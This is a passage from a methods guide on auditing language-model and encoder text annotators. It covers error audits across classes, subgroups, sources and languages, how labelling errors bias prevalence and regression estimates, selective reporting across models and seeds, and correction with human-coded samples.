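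The model then linked 9,627 more mentions that students had marked but not linked. A program rejected any link to a feature outside the shortlist, which happened three times in 10,928 records. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed 1,445 of the accepted links and rejected 1.5% and 2.3% of them, respectively. Nobody checked for links that the model had missed, so these reviews are evidence of high precision but not of high recall.

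Ventirozos and colleagues used the model to screen the students too. Two annotators rarely agreed with it, so they read all 30 of the pair's records, confirmed that both had misunderstood the task, and replaced their labels with the model's. A project that skipped the reading would risk removing the labels of annotators who disagree with the model and then reporting high agreement.

Finally, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Gemini's labels alone. Its F1 was 68.4% on adverts that Gemini had labelled and 55.2% on 210 adverts that people had labelled. The two sets contained different adverts, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap. About a third of a sample of 60 disagreements between Qwen and the human labels were human errors, such as failing to link the word "Immobiliser" to the feature of that name. Qwen's real F1 on those adverts is therefore higher than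 55%, but a team with only Gemini's labels would have reported 68% and had no reason to doubt it.

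## What should an error audit look for?

An error audit is a planned search for differences in error rates between groups of texts that a study may want to compare. An overall score averages over these groups, so a model that agrees with human coders on 90% of texts could be wrong about 5% of the articles from one newspaper and 25% of those from another.

The audit starts with a table that has one row per human-labelled test text. Each row gives the human label, the model's label and probability, and whatever the project knows about the text, such as its date, source, language, length and the author's group. If the project has kept this information, the auditor can count errors separately for any group of texts. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a system that screens TikTok videos, could compare Vietnamese with English clips only because the researchers saved the language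 detector's output, which the system normally discards. The detector gave no confident answer for 74 of the 790 test clips. The researchers kept these as a third group, since dropping them could hide errors on the clips whose language is hardest to identify.

### Errors by class

The easiest check is to count how often the model predicts each label. This would have exposed a failure described in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues, 2026). A PayPal team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 188 transcripts of an AI agent's debt-collection conversations to fill in 18 fields of a compliance report. The model got the "Disposition" field right for 90.6% of 53 new transcripts, but it answered "Pass" every time, so it missed all five "Fail" cases, which are the ones a compliance check is meant to find.

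The team blames its training data, in which 67% of the dispositions were correct. The data still included dozens of "Fail" examples, so the field may also be hard to learn. On another field the system was right every time, which the team credits to 20 artificial near-misses it added to the training data. But a fixed rule always overwrites the model's answer on that field, so the score measures the rule's accuracy. An audit should score the model before and after any such rules.

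Rare classes are harder to check because an overall score barely registers them. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, an encoder with 149 million parameters, on 170,623 terrorist incidents from before 2017 and tested it on 37,709 from 2017 onwards. The task was to assign one or more of nine attack types, and an answer counted as accurate only if all nine yes-or-no decisions were right. Accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 79.3% for ConfliBERT, an encoder pretrained on texts about conflict. These are the F1 scores by type:

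| Attack type | Test events | ModernBERT | ConfliBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing or explosion | 14,578 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Armed assault | 10,365 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Unknown | 4,328 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Attack on a facility | 4,176 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Kidnapping | 3,523 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Assassination | 2,990 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Unarmed assault | 309 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Barricade incident | 233 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
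| Hijacking | 154 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

ModernBERT found only 40 of the 154 hijackings, although Meher had weighted a missed hijacking about 136 times as heavily as a missed bombing during training. Even with 154 hijackings, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 20% to 33%.

The three rarest event types, which make up less than 2% of events, explain only part of ConfliBERT's 3.9-point lead over ModernBERT in accuracy. Meher concludes that the gap between the models lies almost entirely in these types, which is a fair reading of the F1 scores. But judging by the published precision and recall, ModernBERT made about 370 more mistakes than ConfliBERT on them, enough for roughly one point. Most of the rest must come from common types. ModernBERT recognised 1,720 assassinations to ConfliBERT's 2,203, and mislabelled more than 750 others as armed assaults, over twice as many as ConfliBERT did. A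 researcher studying political killings would therefore be wrong to assume that a general encoder is good enough for everything but the rarest events. Meher also took ConfliBERT's scores from published work, so differences in how the two projects prepared the data may explain part of the gap.

Meher then prompted six larger or similar-sized generative models on 2,000 of the test events. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 65.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 61.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 on 56.5%, while three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were right on between 31% and 52%. ModernBERT was right on 75.8% of the same events, but Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly higher macro-F1 (0.60 to 0.58). Gemini did better on all three rare types, though the sample held only eight hijackings, and it had an F1 of 0.07 on "Unknown". About 11% of events in the full test set carry that label, so it probably accounts for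 more than half of Gemini's ten-point deficit in accuracy.

The comparison has other limits. Meher describes the prompt as containing no examples, but the appendix shows five, none of them labelled "Unknown". The prompt also told the models to make their probabilities add up to one, even though an event can have several types. One example in the prompt gives three types probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If Meher applied the same 0.5 cut-off as for ModernBERT, an event with those probabilities would have received no label. The test is reasonable evidence against labelling these events with an inexpensive model and this prompt, but much weaker evidence about larger models in general.

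### Errors by subgroup

*Automating Self-Affirmation Essay Coding*, by Ye, Borman and Borman, reports classifier performance separately for different groups of students. They trained BERT to decide whether a seventh-grader's short essay affirms a personal value. Its Cohen's kappa with human coders was 0.85, compared with 0.83 between the coders. A simpler classifier based on word counts had a recall of 0.84 overall, but 0.90 for girls and 0.80 for boys. BERT's recall was 0.98 for both, and its accuracy was 0.92 for Black and Hispanic students and 0.94 for the others.

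Ye and colleagues don't say how many essays each group contributed. They did not test English learners or students with individual education plans because there were too few. These groups made up 8% and 10% of the students, so the 134 essays that two people coded would contain only about a dozen from each. The essays come from an experiment in which some students wrote about their values and others about neutral topics. The results don't report error rates separately for these two conditions. That comparison matters most for the experiment, because a difference in error rates could create or hide an effect.

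An auditor should start with the groups that the study will compare, and sample enough texts from each. Testing many other groups as well will produce false alarms. If the model is equally accurate on 20 groups, testing each at the 5% level will still flag about one on average. A surprising result for one group is a reason to read a fresh sample from that group before changing the model.

### Errors by period, source and language

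Meher's split by date imitates real use, in which a model labels events that happened after its training data ends. It also shows that the mix of labels can change quickly, since "Unknown" applied to 3.8% of events before 2017 and 11.5% afterwards. A single score for all events since 2017 can't show whether the model got worse each year, so an audit should score each year separately.

The source of a text can matter more than the choice of model. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) predicted which part of an aircraft display GE Aerospace had replaced, using one of three records of the same repair. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 depending on the record, even though they trained a separate model for each. The gap between the customer's complaint and the technician's report was 0.46, far larger than any difference between types of model. If a corpus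 mixes complaints with technicians' reports, one overall score won't show how well a model performs on either.

An error audit should separately test sources that were missing from the training data. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines detectors of machine-written Russian text. A classifier that used only the identity of the source typically ranked human and machine texts perfectly, but at the usual cut-off of 0.5 it typically labelled every human text from an unseen source as machine-written. To find this kind of error, an audit should hold out whole sources instead of random texts from every source.

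The choice of cut-off can also bias some languages more than others. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, used fine-tuned encoders to detect 19 values, such as security or achievement, in news and party manifestos in nine languages. The encoders found 39% too few mentions of values with the default cut-off of 0.5, and 28% too many with a cut-off chosen to maximise macro-F1. Yeste and Rosso then chose cut-offs that made the model apply each label as often as the coders had on validation texts. This brought the total for the whole corpus within 1% of the coders' count, but the totals for individual languages were still wrong.

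Differences between languages may come partly from the coders. Each language had its own team, and the share of sentences coded as expressing a value ranged from 30% in French and English to 86% in Hebrew. That range could reflect the texts or the teams' habits. The corpus includes English translations of all the texts, so two teams could label the same translations to find out.

### Errors by text length and confidence

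Both long and short texts can cause errors. An encoder that processes only the first 512 tokens misses anything later, so its errors on long texts will tend to be false negatives. Very short texts may lack context that a human reader had. Arana-Catania, Pink and Roe (2026), in *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora*, trained models to assign index headings to single pages of Voltaire. One 24-word page ends a passage about the Jewish nation, and the professional indexer filed it under "Juifs". The model, which was given only that page, assigned headings for avarice and hatred. On the twenty shortest pages of one work, the model matched the indexer exactly four times and gave overlapping or plausible headings nine times. The researchers did not find that results were consistently worse on shorter pages, so an auditor should test for an effect of length instead of assuming one.

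Sorting errors by the model's probability shows whether they are mostly low-confidence. If they are, people can review the low-confidence texts. Confident errors are harder to catch because, as *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) points out, the model's own probabilities cannot reveal them. The remote-work encoder is almost always confident, so reviewing its low-confidence texts would cover very little of the corpus.

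### A fresh sample from the labelled corpus

The checks described so far can use the original benchmark, but its texts may be older or easier than those the model went on to label. After the model has labelled the corpus, the auditor should draw a new sample from it, with some texts from every predicted label. Suppose a model flags 20,000 of a million texts, and people read 300 flagged and 300 unflagged ones. They find that 240 of the flagged texts and three of the unflagged ones deserve the label. Precision is 80%. Three misses in 300 unflagged texts is a rate of 1%, which implies about 9,800 missed texts in the corpus and a recall of 62%. But the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, so recall could be anywhere from 36% to 83%.

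Grouping the unflagged texts by the model's predicted probability and sampling from each group can narrow this range, because the model often came close to flagging the texts it missed. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this in a simulation based on notes of a central bank's meetings with firms. Drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten probability bands, instead of sampling at random, cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. The gain would be smaller for a model that assigns low probabilities to most of the texts it misses.

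As with the benchmark, the readers should not see the model's label. At PayPal, a compliance expert marked each prediction as correct or incorrect, which makes it easy to accept a plausible wrong answer. *Who Is the Regression About?* recommends a blind pilot in which a person and a language model both read a few hundred flagged and unflagged records without seeing the outcome that the study will analyse. The pilot then determines where a second, larger round of reading would reduce uncertainty most.

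Auditors should also relabel texts on which the model and the benchmark agree. If they check only the disagreements, their corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it. In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026), one annotator checked software that detects when a teacher is speaking by listening to 4,998 clips, including ones where the software and the transcript agreed. After these corrections, the software's F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.94, so about two thirds of its apparent error came from the transcripts.

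### Reading the texts on which models disagree

Expert time is scarce, so some projects spend it on the hardest texts. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six prompted larger models from different companies label 6,595 statements by mathematics tutors, using a codebook with 30 categories. They measured the disagreement on each statement as

D = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

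where p_c is the share of the n models that chose label c. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. An even split of six models between two labels gives 0.39.

Two experts each spent just under three hours labelling 60 disputed statements and explaining their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol then used their explanations to rewrite the codebook. On 4,032 other statements that the experts had labelled, the six models' combined accuracy was 53.4% with the original codebook, 57.8% with one the experts had refined by hand over six months, and 64.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's version. But the experts had already done those six months of work when they explained the disputed cases, so a new team might gain less from three hours.

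Disagreement between models pointed to the difficult categories. With the original codebook, the weighted F1 was 0.295 on the ten categories with the most disagreement and 0.660 on the ten with the least, so even the categories where the models mostly agreed contained many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Disagreement may therefore become a less useful guide as models improve. A project could apply this method to a small annotator by comparing its labels with those of a prompted larger model, preferably not the annotator's own teacher, whose mistakes it has probably learned.

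Like the keyword sample described earlier, a sample chosen this way needs weights before anyone can estimate an error rate from it. In a hypothetical example, two models label 100,000 texts, and people check 200 on which the models agree and 200 on which they disagree.

| | Texts in the corpus | Texts read | Errors found | Errors implied in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 90,000 | 200 | 10 | 4,500 |
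| Models disagree | 10,000 | 200 | 80 | 4,000 |

The annotator was wrong on 22.5% of the texts that people read. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the corpus, as *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes for human ratings, gives the correct estimate for the whole corpus, 8.5%. More than half of the errors are in texts on which the models agree, so a review of disagreements alone would have missed them.

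This correction requires random sampling within each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that the same applies when the groups are bands of model confidence, so even a poorly calibrated model can define them without biasing the result. In the targeted sampling covered by *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), each text has its own chance of selection and so needs its own weight. He, Zhou and colleagues instead picked disputed statements to cover as many competing labels as possible. That is a sensible way to repair a codebook, but those statements cannot be weighted to give an estimate for the whole corpus.

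### Repeating the audit on new text

A model can keep its accuracy on new texts or lose much of it. Ye and colleagues applied their essay classifier to a later study by a different organisation, and its kappa with human coders on 150 essays was 0.86, about the same as before. The Voltaire models trained by Arana-Catania and colleagues transferred less well. Each had 24 billion parameters, more than the small models discussed here, and was trained on one of two works and tested on both. On the first work, F1 was 0.64 for the model trained on it and 0.45 for the model trained on the other. On the second, the scores were 0.43 and 0.32 respectively.

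The two sets of essays differed very little. Both came from seventh-graders who wrote about 70 words in 15 minutes, and the question for the coder was the same. The two Voltaire works had different lists of index headings, one with 419 and the other with 866, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar labels from that of unfamiliar text. The researchers did not calculate the uncertainty of these scores. A team that keeps its codebook and adds similar texts can expect a result closer to that of the essays, but it still has to check.

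For each new batch, a program can compare the share of each label, the probabilities and the text lengths with those of earlier batches. A sudden change may come from the world or from the model's errors, so people need to read a new random sample. Ye and colleagues recommend double-coding such a sample whenever someone uses their classifier, and retraining it if the context shifts.

*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) shows how much one batch can differ from the rest, though it audits a corpus rather than a fine-tuned annotator. An AI agent searched 26.5 million Slovak web pages for defects and wrote rules to select them. The largest defect was a network of machine-generated pages that makes up 5.3% of the corpus. It was almost absent before 2022 but accounts for 38.7% of the crawl labelled "2023-06", so an audit of older pages would have missed it almost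 completely. The rules use only stored information about each page, such as its web address, so rerunning them all on the full corpus takes under a second.

### How much uncertainty remains

Reading the pages was much slower. One native speaker labelled 255 of them without knowing which rule had selected each. The table shows four of the seven rules and a control group of random pages. Defective pages are those that were junk or not in Slovak.

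| Pages selected | Share of corpus | Pages read | Defective | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated network | 5.32% | 19 | 74% | 51–88% |
| Adult spam network | 0.20% | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 17 | 53% | 31–74% |
| Suspected machine translations | 0.28% | 14 | 7% | 1–31% |
| Random pages | – | 25 | 8% | 2–25% |

The agent counted exactly 1,408,437 pages in the machine-generated network, but between about 720,000 and 1.24 million of them could be defective. Estimating the defective share to within about five percentage points would take a sample of roughly 300 pages instead of 19. The rule for Czech pages passed the 50% threshold for acceptance with nine defective pages out of 17, so it would have failed if one of those nine had been judged not defective.

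These intervals account only for sampling error. Because only one person read the pages, Šuppa and colleagues could not measure how often another Slovak speaker would disagree, which matters most for pages that mix Czech and Slovak. They also clarified the definition of junk after the reader had labelled 117 pages, and the reader reviewed those labels without judging the pages again. The audit measured only precision, so although the random pages suggest that between 0.6 and 6.6 million pages in the corpus are defective, the share that the rules catch is unknown.

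### What an audit report should state

- The version of the model, the cut-off for each label, and any rules that change its answers.
- How the auditor chose the texts, with their dates, each text's chance of selection and the number read.
- Who read the texts, what they could see while labelling, and how often they agreed.
- How often the model predicted each label, with a table of counts comparing its labels with the readers'.
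- Error rates and intervals for every group, period, source and language that the study compares, and a list of those with too few texts to test.
- Error rates for the shortest and longest texts, and for the labels the model was most confident about.
- Any change to the model or codebook after the audit, and the score on new texts after that change.
- When the project will repeat the audit, and what result would lead it to retrain the model.

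## What do labelling errors do to the final estimate?

Take a category that covers exactly 5% of a corpus, and an annotator that finds 90% of the texts in it and correctly rejects 95% of the others. For every 10,000 texts, its labels come out like this:

| | In the category | Not in the category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive label** | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| **Negative label** | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
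| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The annotator labels 9,475 of the 10,000 texts correctly, an accuracy of 94.75%. But it labels 9.25% of the texts positive, nearly double the true prevalence of 5%, and only 450 of its 925 positive labels (49%) are correct. It makes 475 false positives and only 50 misses because negative texts are 19 times as common as positive ones.

In general, if p is the true prevalence, r the recall and s the specificity (the share of negative texts that the annotator labels correctly), the labels show a prevalence of

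q = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

The estimated prevalence equals the true prevalence, p, only if there are as many false positives as misses. With a true prevalence of 5% and 90% recall, that would take a specificity of about 99.5%. Poor labels can also give the right estimate. If an annotator misses 250 of the 500 positive texts in a sample of 10,000 and wrongly flags 250 others, the estimate is exactly 5%, although half of the positive labels are wrong.

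Labelling errors also distort estimated trends. If the true share rose from 5% to 10%, the share estimated from the first annotator's labels would rise from 9.25% to 13.5%, an increase of 46% instead of a doubling.

### Why a larger corpus doesn't help

A researcher who treats the labels as facts will calculate a confidence interval around 9.25%, and the interval narrows as the corpus grows.

| Texts labelled | 95% interval for the prevalence |
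|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6–14.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.5–11.0% |
| 10,000 | 8.7–9.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.19–9.31% |

Only the smallest sample gives an interval that contains the true 5%. Adding texts reduces the random error, but the bias is 4.25 points in every row. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for regressions. When the labelling errors are small and the sample is large, the usual confidence interval has about the right width but the wrong centre.

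In a simulated example from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate gave a 95% confidence interval that covered the true value only about 40% of the time. If the interval had the right width, that coverage corresponds to a bias of about 2.2 standard errors. Using four times as many texts would halve the standard error without changing the bias, so the interval would cover the true value less than 1% of the time.

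### When the errors differ between groups

Labelling errors can also create a false difference between two groups of texts, such as articles from two newspapers. If the true prevalence is 5% and the annotator's recall is 90% in both groups, but its specificity is 95% in the first and 98% in the second, the measured prevalence is 9.25% in the first group and 6.4% in the second, a gap of 2.85 percentage points.

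With 1,000 texts per group, this false gap is statistically significant (p = 0.02). With a million per group, it is about 75 standard errors from zero. The error audit that could expose it uses far fewer texts. Among 300 negative texts from each group, the auditor should expect about 15 false positives in the first group and six in the second, barely enough to show that the rates differ.

Differential error can also reverse a real difference. If the true prevalence in the second group were 7%, the measured prevalence would be 8.2%, still below the first group's 9.25%.

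These differences can arise in ordinary ways. The remote-work dictionary made more false positives when employers added a new field to their adverts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues shifted models' annotations by 12 to 13 points, which could distort any comparison between famous and obscure firms. Researchers can also create the problem by changing models partway through a project. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some prompted models err towards leniency and others towards neutrality, so a switch could reverse a conclusion even if the analysis stays the same. In the example above, replacing a model that has 95% specificity with one that has 98% would lower the estimate by 2.85 points in the month of the switch.

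### The label as the outcome of a regression

Many studies use the labels in a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one or more explanatory variables. The labels can be the outcome or an explanatory variable, and the same errors have different effects in each case.

When the label is the outcome and the annotator is equally accurate in every group, labelling errors shrink the differences between groups. In a simple comparison, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by r + s − 1. This factor is 0.85 for the annotator in the first table, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5. Labelling errors can create a difference where none exists only if they are related to the variables in the study.

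Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial with 10,000 patients in which an annotator reads medical notes for mentions of a side effect. The true coefficient for the drug, in a logistic regression, was 1.0. They compared three annotators:

| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of the side effects in patients on the drug, 1% in the others | 94% | 0.37 |
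| Misses 3% of the side effects in patients on the drug, 30% in the others | 94% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produced the estimate closest to the truth. The other two have almost identical accuracy scores, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

Yang and Wang then reran two published studies with labels from eight prompted open models. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders, whose essays had been scored by trained people. The original effect on writing about social studies was 0.44. With the models' scores, it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) to 0.35 with Gemma 3 (27 billion). All eight effects were positive and significant, so the basic finding held. But the model that agreed best with the human scores, GPT-OSS 120B, did not give the estimate closest to the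 original, so agreement with the coders was a poor guide to the size of the error.

The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it links them to bad news. Crowd workers' labels showed that it does. Labels from both sizes of GPT-OSS gave the same result, while those from Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) reversed it. The crowd workers may also have made mistakes, so the original estimate isn't necessarily correct. Still, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS 120B disagreed on half of the news fragments, so they cannot both have been measuring what the study set out to measure.

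### The label as an explanatory variable

Suppose remote jobs pay $10,000 more than other jobs, and a researcher estimates this premium using the labels from the first table. Only 49% of the adverts labelled remote really are, so the premium raises their average pay by about $4,860. Almost none of the adverts labelled not remote are actually remote, so the premium raises their average pay by only about $60. The estimated premium is the difference, $4,800, which is less than half the true premium.

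In a simple comparison of pay between the two labelled groups, where errors are unrelated to pay, the shrinkage factor is precision plus the share of negative labels that are correct, minus one. That is 0.48 here, compared with 0.85 when the same labels are the outcome. Precision matters most for a rare category, because the group's pay is estimated from only the few texts labelled positive.

In a regression with several explanatory variables, labelling errors in one can also bias the estimated effects of the others, even if those are measured perfectly. If senior jobs are more often remote, and the labels capture remote work badly, the estimated effect of seniority will include part of the remote premium. Seniority may then appear to raise pay when it has no effect of its own, or a real effect may look too large.

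In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) showed both kinds of false conclusion by comparing human labels on 448,000 news-site comments with those from Google's Perspective, a widely used classifier that detects toxic comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it more often wrongly flagged comments whose writers mentioned their race or ethnicity. When toxicity was an explanatory variable, using Perspective's labels hid a relationship between a comment's likes and whether its writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. When toxicity was the outcome, using them produced a small negative effect of likes that did not appear with human labels.

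They also simulated a 74% accurate classifier that missed more cases and made fewer false positives as the outcome rose. The resulting coefficient had the wrong sign. This can happen because such errors remove texts with high outcomes from the positively labelled group and leave those with low outcomes in it.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, published between 2013 and 2021, that used trained text classifiers. They found that 85% reported scores such as precision or recall, but only one study corrected its estimates for classification errors.

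### A pay gap that is too small

*Who Is the Regression About?* gives a real-data example of selective errors. Farahat had the prompted Qwen model label 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not, then regressed pay on the label. The estimated pay premium for remote jobs was about 9% before correction with a human-checked sample and about 15% after.

The label passed the usual check, wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of the non-remote adverts in every part of the data, and 86% of its apparent false positives were found to be remote when someone read the text. But it missed 55% of the remote adverts. It caught short adverts that mentioned remote work near the top and missed long ones that mentioned it once, and long adverts tend to be for better-paid jobs. Among otherwise similar adverts, the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. Counting these jobs as non-remote lowered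 the average pay of the "remote" group and raised that of the other group.

Farahat tested how much this selection mattered by keeping the number of misses the same but choosing them at random. This removed about two thirds of the bias. In 200 resamples of the data, the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the corrected estimate.

The misses also affected which jobs the coefficient describes. Farahat estimated the premium at 0.12 to 0.13 log points (about 13%) for remote jobs and 0.20 to 0.21 (about 23%) for other jobs. A regression with control variables gives a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the smaller group, here the remote jobs. The label missed more than half of the remote jobs, which made this group look even smaller and so increased the weight on its effect.

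That analysis used a prompted annotator, and a fine-tuned one can make a different pattern of errors. Measured against the employers' own remote-work field, the Qwen model made about 300 false positives and 2,600 misses, while a fine-tuned DistilBERT made about 2,700 and 2,500. The fine-tuned model's errors nearly cancel, so it would give almost the right share of remote jobs. Its labels would still be a poor explanatory variable, because many of the positive ones would be wrong. But the employers' field was often wrong, so these counts probably overstate both models' false positives.

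Battaglia and colleagues, who include one of the creators of the remote-work encoder described earlier, tested that encoder's labels as an explanatory variable for pay. They read the adverts it had flagged and estimated a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. If 3% of adverts offer remote work, that rate would make nearly a quarter of the positive labels wrong, even if the encoder missed nothing. When they estimated the remote-work pay premium for each occupation, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals. This is the most relevant evidence here because the encoder was fine-tuned. However, their correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to pay, which Farahat's results give some reason to doubt.

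### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science, collected 13 million labels from 18 models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was that a category is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

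For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression on the human labels and another on the model's. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if only one regression was significant at p < 0.05, or if both were significant but in opposite directions. The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels show no effect and one for hypotheses where they show an effect.

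| Labels from | Found an effect that human labels don't show | Missed an effect | Reversed an effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The smallest models were barely better than random labels. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

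Accuracy only weakly predicted these mistakes. A regression on task, model and prompt features explained about 15% of the variation in which conclusions were wrong. The F1 score accounted for 7.7% of the explained variation, and prompt style for about 0.1%. A better prompt may still help by raising the F1 score. On one task, some models had an F1 of 0.93 and still gave the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. Neither high agreement among human coders nor passing the alternative annotator test predicted correct conclusions.

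Baumann and colleagues calculated these figures by treating the regression on human labels as correct, although it is an estimate too, and two careful teams of coders would sometimes get results on opposite sides of p = 0.05. They report that their results hold when they allow for this. About half of the hypotheses split the texts by a keyword instead of by a variable recorded in the original study. The datasets were also fairly small, from 150 to about 10,000 texts. In a corpus of millions, analyses using model labels would miss fewer real effects but would probably find more false ones, because even small differences in error rates between groups become statistically significant.

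The 18 models, which ranged from 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, were all prompted, and none was fine-tuned for the tasks. The 50% risk for a prompted 1-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an encoder trained on 2,000 labels for the same task, which would usually be much more accurate. Baumann and colleagues argue that the risk applies to any trained classifier, and the results for Perspective and the remote-work encoder support them. But the experiment didn't measure the size of the risk for fine-tuned annotators, so neither 31% nor 50% is an estimate of it.

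### Choosing the annotator after seeing the result

An analyst who tries several annotators and reports only one can often get the result they want. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one of the combinations of model and prompt that Baumann and colleagues tested produced one. By choosing the right combination, an analyst could also hide 98.1% of the real effects and reverse 68.3% of them. Even with only the seven best models, an analyst could produce a false effect or hide a real one in almost 70% of cases. A reader who sees only the published combination can't tell whether it was chosen for its result.

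Fine-tuning gives the analyst fewer choices than prompting, since each new version needs labelled data and a training run. But the analyst still chooses the encoder, the number of epochs and the cut-off that turns a probability into a label. Yeste and Rosso found that one cut-off can undercount a category and another overcount it.

The training seed, which sets the random starting point and the order of the training texts, is the easiest choice to overlook. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten training runs of RoBERTa that differed only in their seed had an average accuracy of 0.70 on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.14. On another dataset, one of the ten identified no positive texts. A test set would expose a run that bad, but it cannot distinguish between runs with similar scores. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), many of the 200 training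 runs of a French encoder on the same 8,000 texts were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. An analyst could keep whichever of them gave the most convenient estimate and truthfully report its good test score. If ten runs each had an independent 5% chance of showing a false effect, at least one would do so about 40% of the time. Runs on the same texts share many errors, so the real figure would usually be lower.

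An honest analyst who makes only one run has a related problem, because the confidence interval ignores how much the estimate would have changed with another choice. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the sources of this variation. Leaving out the terms for interactions between them, the variance of an estimate is roughly

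Var = σ²_text / N + σ²_prompt / V + σ²_model / M

where N is the number of texts, V the number of prompts and M the number of models that the analyst averages over. A larger corpus reduces only the first term.

In Messing's test, three prompted models judged 4,676 comparisons between chatbot answers, using five versions of the prompt. With one model and one prompt, the usual 95% confidence interval covered the target only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, and coverage fell as comparisons were added. The target was the average over all the models and prompts, not the human votes, so the experiment measures consistency and would not reveal a bias that all three models share. In a separate test on the safety of chatbot answers, the choice of model accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt, on its own, for less than 0.5%. Averaging over three models and three prompts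 cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Averaging over every combination would have cost 120 times as much and cut it by only a further 5%.

Messing did not test fine-tuned annotators, but the training seed should add a similar variance term, σ²_seed / R, where R is the number of training runs. If the estimated prevalence varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a single run on a million texts has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The usual formula, based only on the number of texts, would give 0.03. Averaging the estimates from five runs would reduce the actual standard error to about 0.22 points.

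Researchers can prevent selective reporting through preregistration, which means fixing their choices in writing before they see any result. For a fine-tuned annotator, this means naming the encoder, the seeds, the rule for choosing the number of epochs, the cut-off and the regression before linking the labels to the variable of interest. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting the results of every preregistered configuration, because a researcher who registers ten and publishes one still has most of the freedom to choose which result to report.

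Preregistration does not make the labels more accurate. An annotator with a specificity of 95% in one group and 98% in the other produces the same false gap of 2.85 points whether or not the researcher preregistered its use. Removing the gap requires human-labelled texts from both groups.

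## How can a human-coded sample correct the estimate?

A researcher can have people label a random sample of the corpus, compare their labels with the model's, and use the difference to correct the estimate. These methods treat the annotator as a black box, so they work the same way for a fine-tuned encoder as for a prompted larger model, though most tests of them have used prompted models. The examples here use the last section's annotator, which has 90% recall and 95% specificity and labels 9.25% of a corpus positive when the true share is 5%. Suppose the corpus has a million texts and people label 1,000 of them, the correction sample.

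### Working back from the error rates

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978, solves the last section's equation for the true prevalence:

p = (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

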